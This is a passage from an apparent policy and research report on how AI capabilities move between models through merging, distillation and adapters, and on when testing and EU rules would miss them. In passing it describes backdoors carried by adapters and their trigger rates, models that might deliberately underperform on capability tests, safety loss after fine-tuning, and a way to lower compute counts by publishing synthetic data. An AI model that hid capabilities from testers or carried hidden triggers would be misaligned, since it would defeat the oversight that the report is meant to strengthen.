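Researchers have developed ways to match up the units of separately trained networks before merging them, but nearly all merging of language models starts from a shared base. This also ensures that the parent models have the same layers and vocabulary. Subliminal learning is also strongest between models that share a base, so a company that merges its in-house models and distils them into one another has two effective channels for transfer between the same pair of models.

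### How much skill survives

*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports the most favourable figures. Merging specialists based on Qwen3-8B recovered 99.0% of their gains on average, compared with 87.3% for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Merging recovered more of the gains when the specialists' subjects overlapped less (96.6%, against 87.9% otherwise). Computing the merged weights took minutes on a CPU, but choosing the best merge still required test runs on GPUs.

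Chang and colleagues published enough detail to show what happened to each skill when they merged five specialist models. All five came from one 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that can interpret images, and each had a coefficient of only 0.2 in the merge.

| Skill | Base | Merge | Specialist | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 58.3 | 67.5 | 72.9 | 63% |
| General questions about images | 58.2 | 62.3 | 66.4 | 50% |
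| Documents and charts | 71.8 | 77.0 | 79.6 | 67% |
| Finding items on a computer screen | 51.3 | 77.0 | 79.7 | 90% |
| Reasoning about physical space | 51.0 | 54.3 | 56.0 | 66% |

A parent's coefficient is evidently a poor guide to how much of its skill survives, since every specialist had a coefficient of one fifth and the merge recovered at least half of every gap. The figure for computer screens is probably high because the document specialist, which scored 76.1 on that skill, gave the merge a second strong source for it. The science specialist had almost lost the skill, scoring 15.9, well below the base model, but this did surprisingly little harm.

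The merged model also gained skills from parents that had not been trained for them. On two tests of spatial reasoning, it beat the spatial reasoning specialist by 46.2 to 44.2 and by 80.2 to 77.9. The highest scores on those tests came from the specialists in general image questions and in documents. A provenance record that listed each parent only by its intended speciality would therefore point a reviewer to the wrong parent.

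### When merging fails

*Branch and Consolidate*, from researchers at Kuaishou and several universities, reports much weaker results. Its six specialist models had each undergone large-scale supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which moved them far from their shared checkpoint. Averaging their weights recovered 24.1% of their combined gain, Task Arithmetic 37.1% and TIES 42.3%.

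| Skill | Shared checkpoint | Specialist | Averaging | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 71.7 | 75.7 | 73.0 | 72.5 |
| Perception | 59.3 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 60.2 |
| Business tasks as an agent | 72.9 | 74.6 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| Understanding business material | 76.9 | 81.3 | 80.2 | 83.1 |
| General reasoning | 75.3 | 79.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 |
| Reasoning in a specific field | 64.5 | 69.6 | 66.1 | 66.5 |

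Both methods left the model slightly worse at agent tasks and general reasoning than it was before the specialists were trained. With TIES, however, the merged model was better at understanding business material than the specialist, recovering 139% of the gap between the original model and the specialist. This skill accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement from TIES. The merge amplified one skill and damaged two others, so the overall figure of 42% does not mean that every skill was diluted by half.

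The distance between the specialists is a plausible reason why this result fell short of the better ones, and it fits the limit on averaging damage. It can't be the only reason, because Chang and colleagues' specialists also went through different sequences of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The size of the gain matters too. The specialists in *Branch and Consolidate* beat the shared checkpoint by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 12.8 points for Chang and colleagues', so the same loss removes a larger share of the gain.

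KwaiKAT calls this trade-off between skills a "see-saw effect" and thinks merging disrupts structures in the weights that a specialist depends on. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on the previous version of the team's model, states more strongly that direct averaging "causes catastrophic forgetting". Neither report gives scores for a merged model, and both raise the problem to explain why the developers combined their specialists by distillation. The reports are good evidence that experienced developers found merging inadequate, but they don't show how much capability was lost.

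Merging other people's models is even less predictable. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four base models from the Llama and Qwen families and 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random selections with six methods and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Only Task Arithmetic reliably improved on the base model, and even with all 12 versions the average gain was about 1%. Merges of just two versions beat the base model in 49% of cases. TIES hardly changed the average, and two more elaborate methods lowered it.

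This finding shows that merging random models is an unreliable way to get a better general-purpose model. It is weaker evidence about whether a particular skill carries over, because the average of 16 general benchmarks wasn't designed to measure what each version had specialised in. For example, merging all 12 versions of the smallest Llama model with an elaborate method called Iso-C lowered its average score but raised its score on PROST, a test of reasoning about physical objects. The 13% improvement on PROST was the largest gain on any task in the study. That kind of exception matters more than the average to an evaluator worried about one dangerous skill.

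The weights don't show which kind of merge produced them. *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) observes that nothing in a completed merge indicates which subject it failed to recover. Finding out requires testing each skill that matters.

Some developers use a merge only as a starting point. Chang and colleagues and *Branch and Consolidate* first average the specialists, then distil them into the merged model. The score of Chang and colleagues' merge rose from 67.6 to 69.8 after 50 training steps, while a student that started from the base model reached only 66.5. Recording the finished model as "distilled from five teachers" would be accurate but would omit the merge, which contributed most of the skill.

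### Evidence on hazards

Hu and colleagues give the most reassuring evidence. They merged chat models back towards their base models in steps of 10% and tested the results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also measured safety with ToxiGen, a toxic-language test on which higher scores are better.

| Model | Hazardous knowledge | Safety on toxic language |
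|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 56.2% | 43.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, merges | 57.2–58.8% | 43.2–58.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, chat | 56.4% | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 60.8% | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, merges | 60.7–62.5% | 57.8–59.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 58.4% | 82.8 |

Hazardous knowledge scores barely changed, staying between about 60% and 62% for the Qwen merges. Hu and colleagues conclude that merging doesn't release dangerous abilities much beyond those the base model already had. They argue that the merges add no new risk to the public because anyone can download that base model.

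That conclusion is reasonable for this kind of merge, but the test was easy. The chat model and its base had similar amounts of hazardous knowledge, so there was little to transfer. The result doesn't show what would happen if one parent were a specialist in finding software flaws. Most of the merges also scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than either parent. This may just reflect a general improvement, since one Gemma merge scored 44.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 42.4% for the base and 39.8% for the chat model. Even so, evaluating both parents would not have set an upper limit on the merge's hazardous knowledge.

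More worryingly, mixing in just 10% of the base model cut Gemma's safety score from 86.4 to 58.2 and Qwen's from 82.8 to 58.1. The models' capability barely changed, but their propensity changed a great deal. Hu and colleagues say that no merged model was less safe than its base, but every Qwen merge scored slightly below the base's 60.3. The difference may be noise, but it is a reason to doubt their broader claim that a merge between a chat model and its base is inherently at least as safe as the base.

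Merging two separately fine-tuned models gives less predictable results. Song and Zheng report that it is hard to know what a merged model will be able to do, because merging can produce abilities beyond those of the source models. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that individually safe models can become unsafe once merged, although ordinary merges of the same models stayed about as safe as the source models.

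These findings mostly concern what a merged model is willing to do. No published study seems to have measured a merge in which only one parent had a serious dangerous skill. The best available guide is the recovery figures for ordinary skills, which range from a slight loss to more than the specialist's whole gain.

### The arithmetic of an adapter

A LoRA adapter is a task vector in compressed form. Call its two thin matrices B and A, and the large matrix they modify W. If x is the list of numbers entering that part of the network, the output becomes

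W x + B (A x)

The rank is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. At rank 32, twice the rank in the earlier example, the two thin matrices for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contain

2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 numbers

That is 1.6% of the full matrix. The adapter needs fewer numbers because it can represent only some of the possible changes. For example, a rank-1 adapter for a 3 by 3 matrix might have the column (1, 2, 0) as B and the row (0.1, 0, 0.3) as A. Multiplying them gives a matrix whose rows are (0.1, 0, 0.3), (0.2, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0, 0). Six numbers determine all nine entries, but every row has to be a multiple of the same row. A rank-32 adapter can represent any sum of 32 such matrices.

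A small adapter can have a large effect. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), rank-8 adapters trained on a teacher's examples raised average accuracy on a range of tasks from 62.0% to 74.5% across 18 models. An even simpler adapter, in effect a trained steering vector at each layer, reached 74.6%. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers passing between them, that adapter would contain only 131,072 numbers. So few numbers could hardly teach a model much that was new, and these adapters probably drew out abilities the models already had. That should concern evaluators too, because a base model can fail a test for a skill that a tiny adapter would bring out.

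Developers can add the product of B and A to W permanently. The adapter then no longer exists as a separate file, and the result looks like any other fine-tuned model. They can also combine several adapters, but this is easy to get wrong. Adding the two products gives B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, as intended. Adding the thin matrices first and multiplying afterwards gives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

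The last two terms mix half of one adapter with half of the other, and nobody trained the model to use them. Two systems made from the same pair of files can therefore behave differently. Song and Zheng note more generally that methods for merging whole models don't transfer directly to adapters.

### Loading adapters on a running server

W x uses the same matrix for every task, so a server can keep one copy of the base model in memory alongside many adapters and add the B (A x) for whichever adapter each request specifies. Two agents using the same server at the same time may be running different adapters. An engineer can give the fleet a new skill just by copying in a small file and registering its name with the server, without restarting anything or changing the base model.

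Adapter files are small enough to make this routine. *Heirloom* (2026), a paper on personalised models for phones, reports that a rank-16 adapter for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model has 17.4 million numbers and takes up 35 megabytes. Xu and colleagues describe companies that run thousands of adapter-based services. If the company in the coding-fleet example checked that its base model still matched the version it had evaluated, the check would pass whichever adapter was running.

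Software can also choose the adapters, and *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) tests a system that does this for each task. The system drew from three pools: 48 curated adapters for a Llama 2 model, a set of public adapters, and both combined. On unfamiliar tasks, it scored 88.4 with the curated adapters, 85.7 with the public ones, and 89.6 with both, on a scale that adjusts for each task's difficulty. On familiar tasks, adding the public adapters to the curated ones lowered the score by a point.

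An operator whose agents face many unfamiliar tasks thus has a modest incentive to include adapters from strangers. An adapter is then chosen separately for each task, without an engineer deciding that a particular stranger's work should handle it. Unless the server logs which adapter it used each time, people investigating an incident can't tell which system was running.

### Moving an adapter to another base

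Companies have a strong reason to reuse old adapters when they update a base model. Xu and colleagues estimate that retraining one adapter takes about four hours on a powerful GPU, so retraining 2,000 would take about 8,000 GPU-hours.

Their experiments show that an adapter can still work after such an update, though less well. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further on biomedical papers, then Amazon reviews, then computer science papers and finally news, saving a new base model after each stage. An adapter made for the original model scored lower on every new base than on the original, but every new base did better with it than without it. Of the four new bases, the adapter worked best on the last, which had the most further training. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the news articles resembled Llama's original training text. If so, the amount of further training is a poor guide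 to how well an old adapter will work.

Moving an adapter to an unrelated model is harder because the matrices may have different sizes and the units serve different functions. In *Cross-LoRA*, Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025) developed a method that needs no training data and takes about 20 minutes on one graphics chip. It finds the main directions in each base model's matrices, lines up the two sets and projects the adapter's changes onto the new model. They moved adapters between small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and tested them on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They report an average relative gain of 0.85% from the transferred adapters, close to the 0.98% from adapters trained directly on the new model.

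These figures make the method look better than the detailed results do. A simple average of the 16 results in the main comparison gives a gain of 0.67% for the transferred adapters and 1.32% for the directly trained ones. Two results, both on the same set of difficult science questions, account for most of the transferred gain, and seven of the 16 hardly changed. Direct training taught the models very little on most of these tests, so there was often no skill to transfer. The clearest exception is HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Direct training raised the Llama model's score on it from 56.6% to 60.9%, while the transferred adapter raised it only to 56.7%. On the difficult science questions, the transferred adapter gave the same model almost the full benefit of direct training. These results show that transfer between model families can work, but not that it is reliable for complex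 skills.

Moving adapters between models looks more promising for image generators, at least between versions of the same generator. *LoRA-X* (2025) describes specially constrained adapters that carry a visual style from one version to another without retraining. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) extends the idea to ordinary adapters. Both methods depend on related versions having very similar layers, so they provide little evidence about unrelated language models.

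When an adapter doesn't fit a new base model, developers can still transfer its skill through further training. In one of the upgrades that *Heirloom* covers, the new base has fewer layers, a different design for most of them and a different vocabulary, so the old adapter cannot be attached. *Heirloom* instead uses the old personalised model to train the new one. An earlier system, Trans-LoRA, generates synthetic data with the old model and its adapter, then trains a new adapter on that data. Both methods use distillation instead of sharing the adapter itself. A record that listed only the new adapter's base model and training date would not show its connection to the old one.

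*GRAFT* (2026) uses an existing adapter as the starting point for training on a different base model. It also notes that the makers of several adapters in public collections never released their training data. Such an adapter may be the only surviving evidence of what it was taught, and an operator who adopts it can't later fill in the training data in its provenance record.

### How many systems one base can become

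Suppose the company with the coding fleet keeps 20 adapters for one base model, and its server can apply them singly or in pairs. There is one system with no adapter, there are 20 with one, and the number of pairs is 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190. The total is

1 + 20 + 190 = 211 distinct systems

This count assumes one fixed way of combining each pair. If engineers could choose among three sets of coefficients for each pair, there would be 570 versions of the pairs and 591 systems in all. If the server could combine any number of the 20 adapters, there would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, systems even with fixed coefficients.

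The total also grows quickly as the company adds files. A twenty-first adapter creates 21 new systems, because it can run alone or with any one of the other 20. If the company updates its base model but keeps the old one in service, and uses all 20 adapters with both, the original 211 systems become 422.

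## When would testing each finished model miss a transferred capability?

Testing each finished model would miss a transferred capability if the agents in use differ from the ones tested, or if the tests fail to elicit it. A complete test of the final system would catch the capability even if the testers didn't know its source. Nobody can run such a test yet, so a record of a model's ancestors is useful mainly for deciding what to test for and when to test again.

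### The case for relying on tests

A capability test measures what a system can do, and the result is valid even if nobody knows where the skill came from. Government testers, for example, measured Kimi K3's hacking skill without knowing how much of it came from Claude. If an agent can break into a test network, its operator has to restrict it, whether the skill came from a teacher, a merge or ordinary practice. Lineage can't replace a test, because a student of a dangerous model may recover a tenth of its teacher's lead or all of it.

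This argument is right about any decision that depends only on what the system can do now. Testing would be enough if testers had the exact system the operator will run, tests for every skill that matters, and a way to elicit each skill fully. In practice they often lack all three. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes such gaps as a source of uncertainty and adds that they don't prove a hidden dangerous capability exists. That caution is fair because most untested adapters are probably harmless.

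### The agents in use are not what the testers had

Even a small change after a model's evaluation can matter. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), several studies found that fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety training. *DataShield* (2026) looked for the cause inside Llama 3 8B and found that, after harmless fine-tuning, the model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but was more inclined to comply. Although this is a change in propensity, it can give anyone who asks access to a skill that the model used to withhold.

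The size of the effect is hard to measure. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts incoherently and that automated judges are unreliable on such answers. Using a different benchmark or judge could even reverse a conclusion about the effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also change capability. The letter-counting student's accuracy more than doubled after it trained on unrelated answers.

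Some developers try to build safeguards that survive later training. *TamperBench* (2026) compared such safeguards, mostly on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and found no durable protection. An operator that trains a base model further therefore can't assume that the original safety results still apply, whether or not the law requires a new test.

Knowing which version each agent runs also helps after a bad update. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) recounts that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and that outside evaluators then found the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to restore the previous version because it controlled the service and had kept the old weights.

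Even if nobody changes the base model, its evaluation may not cover the agents. The company in the coding-fleet example could run 211 systems, and the report covers one of them. *LoRAScan* (2026) studies a hazardous case in which a company trusts the base model but a third party's adapter contains a hidden behaviour. The base model's maker can't test every combination of base and adapter. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) tells companies that build on Inkling to run their own evaluations for their uses.

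An agent's harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, affects its abilities too. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a system for finding software flaws around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters. The complete system found all nine planted flaws. Without the system's hand-made components, the same model found none by the stricter measure and two by a looser one. They also cite an experiment in which a single model passed from 20% to 80% of 89 terminal tasks, depending on the harness.

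These results partly support testing, because a test of the complete system would have caught the difference. They also show that records of model lineage can miss a skill, because an operator can import one by copying a harness from another fleet.

### The tests don't bring the skill out

No tester can cover every skill, and common benchmarks omit many dangerous ones. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the questions in six widely used benchmarks by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of roughly 11,700 questions about capabilities, 31 concerned offensive hacking and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research.

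Those are general benchmarks. Large developers also run specialised tests, but these also have limited scope. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, excludes backdoors, compromised suppliers and long tasks by autonomous agents, all of which matter to someone running a fleet of agents.

Knowing a model's lineage can help testers choose which capabilities to test for. If one ancestor specialised in finding exploitable flaws, testers should check for that skill even if the finished agent answers customers' questions. Published documents often omit the details of lineage that testers need. For example, Inkling's model card mentions data that was "synthetically generated or augmented" but doesn't mention that Kimi K2.5 wrote some of it. A tester who had only the card would have no reason to look for Kimi's particular strengths. An ancestor can also pass on skills outside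 its speciality, so testers should run these targeted tests in addition to general ones.

A test can cover the right skill and still underestimate it, because the model may refuse to answer or the testers may choose a poor prompt or provide the wrong tools. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) notes that the worst behaviour testers find by prompting is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. The shortfall can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, which evaluates AI models, where the way testers drew out certain skills mattered much more than which version of the model they tested. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) also raises the possibility that a model could recognise a capability test and deliberately hold back.

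Testers can compare a model's score with its ancestor's. If a teacher solves 80% of a set of tasks and its student solves 20%, either the student learned little or the testers haven't drawn out what it learned. Without the teacher's score, 20% would look like an ordinary result, and testers would have little reason to try again with better tools.

### A trigger in one prompt out of a thousand

A backdoor is harder still to find, because the behaviour appears only when a prompt contains the trigger. In the French backdoor experiment, students answered in French on 23.5% of questions that contained a female name and never otherwise. Suppose a trigger works equally well but appears in only 0.1% of test prompts. The probability that a single prompt reveals the behaviour is then

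0.001 × 0.235 = 0.000235

For 1,000 independent prompts, the probability that at least one reveals it is

1 − (1 − 0.000235)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.21

The testers would miss the backdoor about four times in five. The table below shows how many prompts they would need for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The rates for prompts with a trigger come from Dubiński and colleagues.

| Model and prompts | Chance per prompt | Prompts needed |
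|---|---|---|
| Student, random prompts | 0.0235% | about 12,750 |
| Teacher, random prompts | 0.0955% | about 3,140 |
| Student, a trigger name in every prompt | 23.5% | 12 |
| Student, a female name the teacher never trained on in every prompt | 20.2% | 14 |
| Student, a trigger name in an unfamiliar type of prompt | 17.3% | 16 |

Testers who knew only the general kind of trigger would therefore do almost as well as testers who knew the exact names. A lineage record could give them that clue by leading them to the data the teacher trained on. Even if the clue only narrowed the search to 50 possible triggers, testers could try 12 prompts for each, or 600 in total. They would then have about a 95% chance of finding the backdoor, provided the real trigger was among the 50, compared with 21% using 1,000 random prompts.

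The record would also identify the teacher as a better model to test. In this experiment, the teacher answered in French to 95.5% of the questions that contained the trigger, so 1,000 random prompts would have about a 62% chance of exposing its backdoor.

The calculation assumes that testers recognise the behaviour when they see it. They would notice an unexpected answer in French, but they could miss a subtle flaw in a long program even after triggering it.

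Backdoors may not often survive distillation, though. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) cites De Muri and colleagues, who found that standard backdoors mostly fail to pass through a teacher's text because the trigger appears too rarely for the student to learn its effect. They also designed a backdoor that does survive. In *Selective Transfer*'s own experiments, unrelated data passed on knowledge relevant to a benchmark but not a backdoor that made the model refuse requests. Most of the French students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text.

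Adapters are more worrying because installing one copies its weights, so any backdoor comes along intact. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) argues that vetting adapters is a supply-chain problem in its own right, and screens them by analysing their weights. *LoRAScan* instead checks each prompt while the model is running. Either method could catch a backdoor that testers don't know how to trigger.

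### Agents that are safe alone

Testing each agent separately can miss a danger that arises only when several work together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every possible input and still form an unsafe system. A checker can treat the whole system as one larger agent, but for agents within fixed limits, it may have to follow the system for Nⁿ steps, where n is the number of agents and N depends on those limits. If N were 1,000, two agents could require a million steps and four could require a trillion.

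*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested combinations of models on several harmful tasks. One task was to write programs with deliberate security flaws. Claude 3 Opus nearly always refused, and Llama 2 70B usually lacked the skill. Neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. However, Mixtral, another open model, did slightly worse with the smaller Claude 3 Haiku than alone. The gain seems to depend on one model having a skill and the other being willing to misuse it.

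In that experiment, a person combined the models on purpose. A fleet could form a similar mix by accident if one agent inherited a skill and another lost its caution during fine-tuning. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing agents together over many rounds, in the arrangement they will work in, because some failures take time to develop.

That advice is sound for one arrangement, but following it for every arrangement is impractical. The 211 systems in the coding-fleet example could form 22,155 pairs. Knowing the systems' lineage would let the operator start with the pairs that look most dangerous, such as an agent descended from a hacking specialist paired with one whose refusals had weakened.

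### Estimating what later training could add

Testing every new version is expensive, so some developers try to estimate in advance how capable a model could become with further training. OpenAI did this in August 2025, before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested them. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

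The training made a large difference on some biology tests. On long written questions about biological threats, the original model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%. The score of 0 is an extreme case of a test showing less than a model can do, and it could easily be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. The trained version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

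In cybersecurity, the results barely changed. The original gpt-oss had never refused those tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The researchers also trained it on successful solutions written by an internal forerunner of OpenAI's o3 model. This did not help, whereas the coding student models improved sharply after training on a few hundred of a stronger agent's repairs. The difference is probably because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent. Most of its remaining failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly.

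Overall, the trained versions performed below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. An internal OpenAI advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss was also below that level.

This method could help a fleet operator. If a version trained as hard as possible on a dangerous skill stays below the operator's limit, adapters that engineers later train on similar material with less effort will probably stay below it too. The method would also work for accidental gains, because training for harmless purposes can produce dangerous skills, as Wallace and colleagues note.

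The result is an estimate of the upper limit, and Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why it may be too low, including small training sets and basic tools. They also used a near-final checkpoint, not the exact model OpenAI released. METR (2025) reviewed the method for OpenAI and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. It also noted that OpenAI had not published its thresholds for what counts as "High".

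A more basic weakness is that the estimate depends on the attacker's budget, and capability transfer lets attackers benefit from training that someone else paid for. METR's review did not cover the case where a better-resourced organisation, such as a biology start-up, retrains the model extensively and then releases the weights. Anyone could then merge that model with their own or use it as a teacher, and so benefit from training that cost far more than the study assumed.

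Such estimates also become outdated as better teachers appear. In the 2025 study, no model, including o3, could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Riegler and colleagues report that by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The networks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a student trained by a 2026 model could plausibly exceed a 2025 estimate.

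Other developers have since adopted the method. Thinking Machines used a worst-case fine-tuning study, along with other tests, before releasing Inkling in July 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) says the company mainly considered whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open models, and concluded that this was unlikely. The company has not yet decided what increase in capability should lead it to pause a release.

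In November, Thinking Machines held back the weights of its next model until outside safety tests were complete. Meanwhile, customers could fine-tune the model on the company's own service, according to its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). The company can monitor that service, but customers could still create new versions before the testers finished with the original.

Comparing a model with what is already public may be reasonable when deciding whether to release it, but it is a poor standard for a fleet. An operator needs to know whether the agents are still within the limits of their own evaluation, and can't learn that from the abilities of other companies' models. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could add up to a dangerous level of capability. The same could happen to a fleet that gains one small adapter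 after another.

### Monitors set for a weaker model

Operators rely partly on tests of the agents' capabilities to decide which actions to block and how many transcripts to review. If the agents become more capable after those tests, the risk can rise even if the monitors work as designed.

As an invented example, suppose a fleet makes ten seriously harmful attempts a year, the monitors stop 90% of them, and the agents are capable enough to succeed in 2% of the rest. The expected number of successes per year is

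10 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.02

At a 2% success rate, the operator can expect the agents to succeed once every 50 years, and might reasonably accept that. If a transferred skill raises the rate to 40%, the expected frequency rises to once every two and a half years. The monitors would still stop nine of the ten attempts each year, so the operator would see no change in the alerts. The 90% catch rate would also be doubtful, because the operator measured it on the weaker agents.

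Some monitoring relies on tests showing what a model can't do. In chain-of-thought monitoring, the monitor reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says developers who rely on this must show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it can't write out its reasoning. If an operator adds an adapter, that result may no longer hold, and someone has to test the model again.

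Until new tests are complete, a cautious operator could set the monitors as if the agents were as capable as their strongest known ancestor. This would produce more false alarms and more transcripts for people to read. The agents could still be more capable than assumed, because a student model can surpass its teacher.

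## Which changes oblige a developer to test again?

None of the main European or American rules requires a new test just because one model learned from another. Most depend on how much computing went into a model, who changed it and who will use it. A small student of a very capable teacher can therefore fall below the computing thresholds, and a newly trained adapter almost always will. The rule that best fits capability transfer, in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, calls for developers to repeat their risk assessment when their reasons for accepting a model's risks no longer hold.

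### A developer's own changes under EU law

The EU's AI Act puts duties on anyone who develops a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks competently, and supplies it in the EU. The duties are much heavier for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose developers must evaluate them and reduce their risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. They don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

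The Commission considers a model to be the same model from the start of its main pre-training run until the end of its use. Anything its developer does to it during that time, including fine-tuning, is part of one lifecycle. The developer of a systemic-risk model has to keep assessing its risks throughout that lifecycle. For other models, the developer has to update the documentation after a new round of training but does not have to run a safety test.

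The Commission says it chose this broad definition because distillation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It doesn't say whether a student distilled from a developer's own model belongs to the teacher's lifecycle or starts a new one. If it belongs to the teacher's, the duties that apply to the teacher also apply to the student, however small the student is. The Commission's rules for counting compute suggest that it would classify the student separately, but a developer would be unwise to rely on that without asking the Commission.

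The Act can also cover a model that is never released to customers. The guidelines treat a model as supplied in the EU if the developer uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". An internal checkpoint that generates training data for a commercial coding agent arguably fits that description, though the Commission doesn't give this example.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that developers who sign the Code must complete a full assessment before putting a systemic-risk model on the market. They must repeat it if the conditions behind their judgement that the risks were acceptable no longer hold, or if how people use the model or build it into other systems changes substantially. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at points they have set in advance, such as after a certain amount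 of time or further training.

The first of those conditions could apply to a skill transfer however little computing the transfer took. Suppose a developer accepted a coding model's risks because it had failed every test of exploiting software flaws. Adding an adapter trained on the output of a model that passes such tests would put that reasoning in doubt. But to recognize this, the developer would have to know which model generated the adapter's training data. The condition also applies only to models with systemic risk.

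### How the EU counts computing

The rules for counting operations largely determine which routes of transfer bring a model under the heavier duties, because so much depends on the 10²⁵ threshold. Developers must generally count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, but the Commission makes several exceptions.

| Computing spent on | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|
| Training the model, including fine-tuning | Yes |
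| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the models whose weights go into a merge | Yes |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No |
| Training helper models, such as one that supplies rewards | No |
| Evaluations | No |

The different treatment of merging and distillation has an odd result. As an invented example, suppose a base model took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and turning copies of it into five specialists took another 5 × 10²³ each. If the developer merges the specialists, all that training counts, even if the shared base counts only once:

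8 × 10²⁴ + 5 × (5 × 10²³) = 1.05 × 10²⁵

The merged model is over the threshold. If the developer instead distils the specialists into another copy of the base model, the specialists' extra training no longer counts. The student model's total is then 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations, including 3 × 10²³ for the distillation itself, which is under the threshold. But distillation often passes on more of the specialists' skill than merging does.

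The exception for public data is also easy to exploit. A developer that publishes its synthetic dataset no longer has to count the compute used to generate it, even though the student model learns exactly the same things. The Commission does have a sensible reason for the exception, since nobody can reliably tell public synthetic text from other public text.

Some in the industry objected to counting the computing used to generate synthetic data at all. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training mix, and that it is "technically infeasible" to isolate the computing behind the portions they do use. The Commission kept the requirement. Its guidelines give the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on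 the best 10. The computing for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find the best 10.

That answers much of the objection, since a developer doesn't have to isolate the useful samples if the discarded ones count too. A rough estimate needs only the number of tokens generated and the size of the model that wrote them, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%. The objection is stronger when a developer bought the data from a contractor who won't say which model wrote it. The line between discarded samples and failed experiments in generating data, which don't count, is also unclear. A developer that generates ten datasets and uses one could put the other nine in either category.

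### When another company makes the change

Many operators start from someone else's model, and the EU has a separate test for them. A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original has systemic risk, a company that exceeds this threshold must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties for models with systemic risk. If the original doesn't have systemic risk, the company's duties cover only the modification.

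The engineers in the coding-fleet example would come nowhere near a third. Suppose they downloaded a base model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. For ordinary language models, the Commission estimates training at six operations per parameter per token:

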